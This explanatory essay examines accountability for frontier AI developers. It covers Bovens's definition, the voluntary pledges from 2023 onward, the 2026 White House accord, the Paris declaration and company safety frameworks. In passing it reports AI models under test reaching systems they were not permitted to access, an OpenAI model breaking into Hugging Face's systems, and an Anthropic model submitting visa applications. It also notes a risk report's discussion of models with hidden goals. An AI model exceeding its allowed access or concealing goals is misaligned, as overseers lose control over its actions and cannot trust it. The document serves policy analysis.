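# What Real Accountability for Frontier AI Developers Would Require

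## What accountability means and how to test for it

Political scientists use "accountability" to mean a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another. The second party can question the explanation, judge the conduct and see that consequences follow. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have such relationships with governments, courts, auditors, their own boards and employees, and the public, though some of these relationships are much weaker than others. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026, leaders of the largest of these companies said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. It therefore matters who else can hold them to account, and what that would take.

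Accountability was practiced before English had a word for it. Elected officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence, according to *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), which surveys the idea across several fields. The English word comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England made landholders count what they owned, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. At that time subjects answered to their ruler, but this reversed over the following centuries, and today the word mostly describes authorities answering to citizens.

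### Bovens's definition

Recent writing on AI often borrows its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, wanted to find out whether the European Union had an "accountability deficit", as many scholars said. He compared the concept of accountability to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". People used the word for everything from transparency to courteous public service, and nobody could settle the question while its meaning was that broad.

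His own definition is deliberately narrow. In its short form, accountability is "the obligation to explain and justify conduct". The long form has seven conditions, and a relationship must meet all of them to count as accountability. For example, if a minister's department has badly overspent on a railway and everything works, the rules oblige her to appear before parliament, where she gives her reasons, takes questions and hears the verdict. She may then lose her job.

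| Condition | The minister's appearance without it |
|---|---|
| An actor answers to a forum | She explains the overspend in a speech to whoever turns up. Nobody in the hall has the standing to take it further. |
| The actor has an obligation | She comes in good years and stays away in this one. |
| The actor must explain and justify | She reads out the totals. Members learn what she spent and never learn why. |
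| The account concerns the actor's conduct | She talks about how much passengers will enjoy the new trains. |
| The forum can ask questions | She reads a statement and leaves. |
| The forum can pass judgment | Members question her for six hours and go home without deciding whether the overspend was acceptable. |
| The actor may face consequences | Parliament condemns her, and she knew beforehand that this would cost her nothing. |

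The last condition is weaker than it may seem, because Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, not that anyone impose them. Fines and criminal penalties count, and so does a call for a minister's resignation, which rests on unwritten rules. Bad publicity can be enough. In one of his examples, coverage of nepotism and corruption allegations ruined the public image and career of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner.

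One body does not have to do everything. *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability* (Bovens 2006), a longer first version of the article, describes a division of labour in which an ombudsman or audit office gathers the facts, parliament debates them, and a minister, the media or the electorate imposes the penalty. For AI companies, this means that an auditor with no power to punish may still be part of a working arrangement, provided that someone with that power reads the audit.

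### What accountability is not

People most often confuse accountability with transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition. A published document is available to everyone and therefore is not addressed to any particular forum. In the 2006 version, he observed that when public agencies publish annual reports, a debate follows only if a journalist, an interest group or "a lonely Internet activist" notices something and prompts, say, a parliamentary committee to act.

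Responsibility, in the sense of a conscientious attitude, describes what an actor does unprompted. A developer that employs hundreds of safety researchers may well be acting responsibly, but that doesn't establish whether it answers to anyone. Liability is legal exposure to damages or penalties. It can provide the consequence without the other elements of accountability, since a company can settle a lawsuit without explaining anything.

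Control in advance is harder to separate out. Orders, financial incentives and regulations all steer conduct, but they do so without requiring anyone to explain himself to a forum afterwards. Bovens therefore counts accountability as one form of control among several. It looks backwards, although its effects reach forwards, since a minister who expects hard questions will adjust her policy before they come. (Looking backwards has an obvious limit when the harm is irreversible, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want someone able to intervene before such decisions take effect.)

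Much of the remaining confusion comes from two different uses of the word "accountability", which *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes. American writers in particular often use it as the name of a virtue, so that calling an official accountable means praising her as open, fair and responsive. The political scientist Melvin Dubnick found the word in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, including an Arafat Accountability Act. Most of these bills hardly used the word again, let alone defined it. British, Australian, Canadian and continental European scholars more often use it to mean a mechanism through which a forum can hold an actor to account.

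A developer can behave admirably without being accountable in the mechanism sense, if it answers to nobody. It can also behave badly and still be accountable in that sense, if a regulator questions, condemns and fines it. The mechanism is also much easier to test for than virtue. A regulator either has the right to demand an answer or doesn't, but people disagree about what virtuous conduct requires of an AI company, and the standard varies with the period and the observer's politics.

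### Who the forum can be

Bovens sorts forums into five types. Political forums are voters, elected representatives, parties and, increasingly, the media. Legal forums are courts, which apply detailed written standards and can compel an answer, so he regards legal accountability as the least ambiguous kind. Administrative forums include auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen and supervisory authorities. Many have few enforcement powers and rely on the authority of the minister or parliament they report to. Professional forums consist of peers, as when a medical tribunal holds a doctor to a code that binds the whole profession. Social forums are interest groups, charities, customers and the public. The obligation to answer to them is mostly moral, and Bovens leaves open whether they are full forums, because they often can neither pass judgment nor impose sanctions.

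Most organisations face several forums at once, each with its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The forums, in turn, face the problem of many hands. Large organisations act through committees whose members come and go, and their conduct emerges from what he calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A court can avoid working out who did what by treating the whole organisation as the actor, but this lets individuals hide behind the company. Judging each person on their actual contribution is fairer but takes much more work.

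All of this theory concerns ministries and public agencies, but AI developers are private companies. Bovens's 2006 version extends public accountability to private bodies that exercise public privileges or receive public funding, a description that fits AI developers only partly at best. Kun (2025) argues instead, in *Can AI be Accountable?*, that AI should be accountable because it is powerful and hard to inspect, and the people it affects need protection from it. His precedent is Magna Carta. Clause 61 of the 1215 charter created a body of 25 barons, let any four of them bring a grievance to the king and claim redress, and allowed the 25 to enforce the charter "with all their might". The barons could demand an account because of what the king's actions did to them. People affected by an AI company's decisions can make much the same claim, though they will need a legislature or a court to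 make it binding.

### What accountability is for

An arrangement can meet every condition and still do little good. *Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) found that critics complained of both too little and too much accountability without saying what standard they were using, and proposed three purposes to judge it by.

For democratic control, the test is whether elected representatives learn what the actor did and whether the actor has reason to follow their wishes. For preventing abuse of power, or to "keep the bastards honest", as Bovens and colleagues put it, the test is whether the forum can investigate properly, make sense of what it finds, and impose sanctions credible enough to deter. For learning, which they say keeps actors "smart and sharp", the test is whether the actor gets accurate and timely feedback from a forum strong enough to take seriously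 but safe enough that the actor does not spend the whole time defending itself.

The purposes conflict, because a forum that frightens managers may stop abuses but also teach managers to hide their mistakes. The same article applies the yardsticks to the oversight boards of eight Dutch executive agencies. The boards met about once every two months, saw the major policy documents early enough to change them, and gave advice that managers took seriously. They did well on learning but not on the other two purposes. They tended to side with management when an agency clashed with its minister, and their discussions dealt more with future plans than with past performance. One manager said, "It is not really that we have to ask their permission". A safety board inside an AI company could easily turn out the same way, useful to the executives but of little help to anyone outside.

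Adding more oversight does not reliably fix this. Bovens and colleagues cite research on an "accountability trap", in which officials under frequent scrutiny get better at satisfying their overseers without getting better at the job. The democratic standard also needs some adjustment before it can apply to a private company. In government, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to civil servants, and each group answers to the one that delegated power to it. An AI developer is not part of this chain unless a legislature includes it.

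### The dispute over the definition

Staffan Lindberg, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, thinks Bovens's definition has had more success than it deserves. In *Mapping accountability* (2013), he accused the "Utrecht School" of "reinventing the wheel and giving it a new name". He had counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of accountability in the literature and saw no need for another vocabulary because he thought a good definition already existed. That definition has five parts: an agent, a domain in which the agent has discretion, a principal, the principal's right to make the agent inform it and justify decisions in that domain, and the principal's right to sanction an agent that fails to do so.

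Lindberg's complaint about originality is mostly fair, and Bovens lists his predecessors in a footnote. But the new vocabulary is useful here. Lindberg's timeline of accountability starts when the principal transfers decision-making power to the agent, and no public body gave AI companies their power that way. A court is also not the principal of the companies it judges. Bovens's term "forum" covers both cases. Lindberg also objects that Bovens misreads "sanction" as meaning only punishment, but this objection is weaker than its tone suggests. Bovens avoided the word because it sounded formal and negative and seemed to exclude rewards, and Lindberg himself writes of a right "to punish a failure" when describing the fifth condition.

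The important disagreement is over what a forum must be able to punish. Some scholars require no sanction at all. Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, replied that decision-makers would then hold themselves to account "only as much as they like". Bovens agrees that consequences must at least be possible, but he and Lindberg differ on how much is enough. For Lindberg, the forum need only be able to punish a refusal to answer. An ombudsman who cannot penalise a bad decision, but can go to court when an office withholds information, fully meets his definition. Bovens uses ombudsmen to make a different point: that a forum without formal sanctions can still be very effective in getting people redress. Kun accepts a sanction either for refusing to answer or for the conduct itself, and holds that without any sanction there is no accountability.

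This difference matters for AI law. A statute might fine a developer for failing to file a safety report but attach no penalty to anything the report reveals. It would pass Lindberg's test, but it would meet Bovens's definition only if the report's contents could harm the developer in some other way, such as by angering customers or prompting a parliamentary inquiry. There is no need to choose between the definitions, as long as we state for each arrangement whether the forum can punish a developer for failing to report, for its conduct, or for both.

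Lindberg is more persuasive on standards, which Bovens's seven conditions leave implicit. Nobody can evaluate conduct without a clear picture of what is acceptable. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, adopts Bovens's account but makes standards one of five required elements, along with the actor, the forum, the process of explanation and the implications.

### A four-step rating

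Safety frameworks and system cards, two kinds of company document that come up constantly in AI oversight, supply information but don't give anyone the right to ask questions about it. A safety framework contains a developer's published rules for testing models for severe risks and for what it will do at given danger levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that these commitments give regulators, investors and the public something to check the developer's conduct against. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its tests and known risks. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a standardised, machine-readable system card that would also track security flaws and their fixes across versions.

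With the developer as the actor and the forum identified, Bovens's conditions come down to five elements. *Obligation* is a duty to give an account that the developer cannot drop at will. (Bovens also counts self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits.) *Information* is what the forum learns about the developer's conduct and the reasons for it. *Debate* is the forum's ability to question the developer and get answers. *Judgment* is the forum's own finding, based on a standard, on whether the conduct was acceptable. *Sanction* is a formal or informal consequence the developer may face after the judgment.

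Bovens treats accountability as either present or missing. That is too coarse for AI, where companies volunteer some of what a law might demand and some laws are too new for anyone to have used them. The following scale, which none of the works above proposes, gives each element one of four ratings:

- Absent: nobody has the duty or power in question, and nothing of the kind happens in practice.
- At the developer's discretion: it happens, perhaps often and well, and the developer could stop it tomorrow.
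- Required by law but unused: the law provides for it, and no known case has yet put it to work.
- Exercised: it has happened in an identifiable case, and the developer could not simply have opted out.

Separating the last two ratings departs from Bovens, who considers the possibility of a sanction enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues are stricter about powers to halt an AI system, and call one that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". That seems right as a rule about evidence. But an "unused" rating shouldn't count as a failure, because a power may never need to be used if companies fear it, and every new law starts with this rating.

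Suppose a company voluntarily publishes a long safety report with every new model, in a country where nobody is entitled to question it. Obligation is at the developer's discretion, because the company can skip the next report. Information is also at its discretion, because the company chooses what goes into the report, even if the result is candid and runs to hundreds of pages. Debate is absent, because the company can ignore journalists' questions. If it regularly answered them, debate would rise only to the developer's discretion. Judgment is absent because, although many people will have opinions about the report, none of them speaks for a forum to which the company answers.

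Sanction is the hardest element to rate. A damning passage in the company's report might drive customers away, and Bovens does count bad publicity as a consequence. But the damage depends on an outsider happening to notice the passage, and it doesn't result from any finding about the company's conduct, so the rating for sanction is "absent". Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a record of decisions makes an organisation answerable without making it accountable. The company's report doesn't even make it answerable, because nobody can demand an answer.

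A law that made the report compulsory would raise the ratings for obligation and information but not the other three. If the law also let a regulator demand written answers within thirty days, the rating for debate would rise to "required by law but unused" and stay there until the regulator sent its first letter and got a reply.

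## Voluntary pledges to governments, from 2023 to the 2026 White House accord

Since 2023, governments have repeatedly asked AI developers to sign legally non-binding safety pledges. The pledges have become more specific over time, and the newest American ones include dates, but a company that breaks a pledge still faces no set penalty.

### The 2023 and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made eight commitments. The companies promised to test models before release, partly through "red-teaming", in which testers act as attackers. They would share information about risks with governments and each other, protect their model weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model), and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also watermark AI-generated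 audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The pledges asked little that was new of the leading companies. Lawyers at Slaughter and May observed in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that developers already red-teamed their models, and that the text didn't specify what the testing would involve or who would do it. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so on a strict reading it did not apply to GPT-4 or Claude 2. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that some pledges called for third-party oversight but didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

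The administration presented the commitments as a first step. In the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, it promised to follow them with an executive order and an effort to pass bipartisan legislation. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Ten months later, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories from outside the United States included Zhipu in China, Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The companies' main promise was to produce safety frameworks.

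### How far companies kept the 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on the 2023 pledges, but not on the Seoul commitments. They broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted word for word from the text. For each indicator, they searched for material each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

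The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir has a zero in one list and full marks in the detailed table. Either figure is the lowest for any commitment. The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

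Watermarking scored highest, at 92%, but this figure is inflated because a company that makes no audio or image models can pass all four watermarking indicators without doing anything. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84% on watermarking. Passing these four indicators, out of 30 overall, adds 13 percentage points to a company's total score.

The 53% is better evidence of how much a determined outsider could find out about the pledges than of how many promises companies kept. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights extremely well but keep its methods secret for security. The passes are also uncertain, because they rest on the company's own documents. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships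 with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The true rate of compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

The scores also don't measure what the pledges changed. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies report their models' capabilities, which they have strong commercial reasons to do even without a pledge.

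The study's most damaging findings are about standards. The researchers had to invent their own criteria because the White House text had none, and even then the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 pairs, largely because the wording was so vague. The text didn't define what would count as a failure to "protect children" or "advance privacy", so an official who wanted to declare a company in breach would have struggled to prove it. No official had that job, because the White House set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be precise, fit the particular kind of company, and let the public verify them, for instance through a report six months after signing.

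### The White House accord

Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here means AI, and Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term the same day. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later announcements. Microsoft and Amazon, both among the first to sign in 2023, did not sign the accord.

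The accord runs to two pages. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
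2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed recent incidents in which models under test reached systems they were not supposed to access.

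The 2026 accord is better drafted than the 2023 text. It covers a handful of companies near the frontier, and it would be fairly easy to check whether a company has an auditor or a board committee. But the staff who run the controls, the internal team and the auditor all report to the board committee, and the accord names nobody outside the company for the committee to report to.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen so far. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord had no enforcement mechanism. Bovens thought organisations have a mostly moral obligation to interest groups and the public, and it is odd that the president of the United States would settle for the same kind of obligation.

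The administration has since created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, and Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that this prompted the task force's first "action". Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that by mid-October the task force had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Without statutory authority, the task force would need the president or another agency to act on that warning.

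### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the six companies and the task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

| By the end of | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
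| December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for those controls |
| January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The dates are an improvement because a journalist can call six companies on New Year's Day and ask each who its auditor is. But the commitments are still voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire a firm in December and give it a very long schedule without missing any deadline.

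The schedule is also awkward. The auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards have to exist, so they may have little to audit against at first. The standards are internal, so their strictness is largely up to the company. Each company will only "aim" to have its board committee meet by the end of January, which is probably too early for the committee to have a finished audit.

Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the five new commitments requires the findings to go to the task force or the public. An independent auditor (a term that itself needs a definition) may therefore write a scathing report that only the company's directors read. The roadmap is the only item that clearly has to be public, and it describes controls the company plans to have.

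### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, France gathered signatures for a broader text. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Government of the Netherlands, lists the leaders of nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States and China did not sign. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed the declaration.

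Parts of it go further than the accord. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. All parties agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight.

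That last promise appears to provide an outside forum with a standard to apply, which the White House accord lacks, but it offers much less than that for the two largest American signatories. Their own government did not sign, and Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, says that no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong with a frontier model.

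Elsewhere the declaration's wording has many loopholes. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that allows no independent evaluation today could argue that this is its existing practice. On incident reports, the signatories "recognize the value" of sharing information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration has no deadlines, no common limit on acceptable risk, no penalties and no one appointed to check compliance. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks effective enforcement.

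### What pledges are good for

The best argument for pledges is that they can take effect faster than legislation. Congress was at an impasse when the companies signed the accord, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI. The accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing. A federal bill introduced the same day would probably not have reached a committee hearing by then.

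Pledges are also flexible. Wang and colleagues, who have little enthusiasm for voluntary measures, grant that they let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than minimising legal risk, and follow one set of practices across countries with different legal systems. This flexibility is useful because nobody yet knows which safety tests work best. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. The accord may lead to a formal self-regulatory body. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may allow industry leaders to set one up for safety and security standards. Such a body could at least set and apply a common standard,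 if its members gave it the power to rule against them.

Supporters also hope the pledge will become law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord "is a start", and its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. At the federal level, the record so far is poor. The 2023 pledges did lead to an executive order, but Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. The promised legislation never arrived, and three years later the federal successor to those pledges is another voluntary accord, which Duball describes as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes. Still, the accord's demands are concrete enough for a legislature to copy into a statute, unlike the 2023 pledge to "advance privacy".

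A company can withdraw from a voluntary pledge without penalty. It can also remain a signatory and do very little, which is probably the greater danger. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can give the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, responding to the accord, called for "robust legal liability", regulation and a change to the race between developers. Trahan wants Congress to require third-party audits and give federal and state regulators the power to enforce safety frameworks.

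### Reputation, contracts and the threat of a law

Defenders of pledges can reply that AI companies that break them risk informal penalties, including a damaged reputation, lost government contracts and harsher rules.

Reputation gives companies some reason to keep their pledges, because they want public confidence and can lose it. *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports Zuckerberg saying that the point of the accord was to give the public and customers "confidence" in the technology. Ranking Digital Rights offers a precedent for using reputation in this way, having scored telecommunications and technology companies on their respect for users' rights since 2015. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study, based on internal documents and interviews with companies and campaigners, which found that the organization's index gave social movements newsworthy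 information they could use.

A company gets good publicity on the day it signs a pledge, but bad publicity only if somebody discovers a breach. The White House accord makes discovery unlikely where it matters most, because the audit findings go to the company's board. Fear of embarrassment will probably make companies hire the auditors, since anyone can ask in January whether they have, but it will do much less to make them fix the problems the auditors find.

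Loss of government contracts could be a much stronger penalty. Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), a weak source, reports that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and that the company is contesting the label. If so, Washington is able and willing to hurt a frontier developer commercially. But this would be a sanction for breaking a pledge only if it followed from a finding that the company had done so, and neither the 2023 commitments nor the accord makes federal contracts depend on compliance. Punishing developers for other reasons encourages them to stay on good terms with the government rather than to keep their safety promises.

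The threat of legislation influences companies. In May 2026, sources at top AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House, and Axios reported that the labs saw a need to do so to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). The executive order that followed suggests that such bargains can end in weaker terms. An early draft would have made government vetting of new models mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order Trump signed in June made vetting voluntary and set a review period of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version. Politico called this the industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

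So the threat of legislation helped persuade companies to negotiate, but it weakened during the talks. It is also poorly suited to punishing a breach, because a new law would apply to every developer, including those that had kept their promises, and Congress could pass one whether or not anyone had broken a pledge. In Bovens's terms, the threat is control in advance rather than accountability.

With the US administration as the forum, the accord leaves obligation, information and debate to the developers' discretion, since they choose whether to stay in the accord, what to disclose and whether to meet the task force. Judgment is absent, because nobody outside a company has the job of ruling on whether it complied. Sanction is also absent, because the informal pressures, though real, do not depend on such a ruling.

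## Company safety frameworks and internal boards

Most frontier developers now have the kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine of them contain danger thresholds, and eleven contain rules for securing model weights. The frameworks are far more detailed than the pledges of 2023. However, each developer writes its own rules, runs the tests, decides whether the results are good enough and can change the rules afterwards.

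### How a safety framework works

A developer starts by listing the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. For each one, it sets a threshold by describing the ability that would make a model dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

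The developer then tests the model. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff run "early warning evaluations" and set an alert level meant to flag a model that may reach the threshold before its next full assessment. They give the model tools and extra computing power because its users will have them. OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to comply with American and European laws. It explains that some tests can rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has, so the finding rests on "a holistic judgment". OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

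Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards. OpenAI requires them before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. Google's staff must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough to deploy. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons include filters on dangerous requests, checks on users who get exemptions, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. Finally, someone inside the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

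OpenAI went through these steps in 2026 with a model called Astra. In August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks, and another OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both as reasons for slowing down. The company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest model for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold.

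So a framework can delay a company's work and cost it money, at least when the company is willing to follow it. But according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI had just called its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

### Who signs the decision

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
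|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | "OpenAI Leadership", advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who can overrule | The board, which normally hears after the decision | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Nobody named |
| Who changes the rules | The same two people propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | For the 2026 framework, the legal department runs the process and the committee sees material changes | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes |

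The governance section of Google's framework is three sentences long and names no person, committee or job title. If a Google model caused a disaster, a parliamentary committee couldn't tell from the framework whom to summon, which is a clear example of Bovens's problem of many hands. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the section thin and criticizes the limited external accountability, but describes the April 2026 update as an improvement overall.

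Anthropic names its decision-makers, but gives one of them an awkward combination of jobs. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, interpret it, approve releases under it and receive reports that the company has broken it. As safeguards, staff can report to another executive instead, and at least one board member must receive any report about the officer. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

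The officer and the chief executive have to make difficult decisions with little guidance on how much risk is too much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers the possibility that a model has severe, undetected hidden goals. Anthropic argues that this is "very unlikely", and that even then catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Someone must decide whether "somewhat likely" is good enough, and the policy's only test is whether the benefits justify the risk. In one section of the report, Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment.

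The best rule in Anthropic's policy applies when a major reason for going ahead is that the model adds little risk because rivals' models are just as dangerous, an argument every developer will find tempting. In that case, the two executives cannot approve the risk report alone, and both the board and the Trust must agree.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A February 2026 revision removed that wording. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the revision the most significant update yet.

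Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem: if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures alone. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

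The argument is reasonable, and many people who want AI regulation make it too. But Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice. In its defence, Anthropic published the change, and a company that expects to break a commitment does better to say so in advance. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the old policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks and with inspiring state laws. He objects that the new policy relies on arguments that only Anthropic has to find reasonable.

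Part of the old commitment still applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Clear evidence about competitors will be hard to get while several companies release comparable models within weeks of each other.

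In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. It announced this in an amendment to its share prospectus, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, had said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Still, it is telling that the company made the broader admission in a document where misleading investors is illegal.

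Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The announcement came nine months after the company dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic deserves credit for pausing, but it set the terms itself and can end the pause whenever it likes.

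### What happens when a rival is less careful

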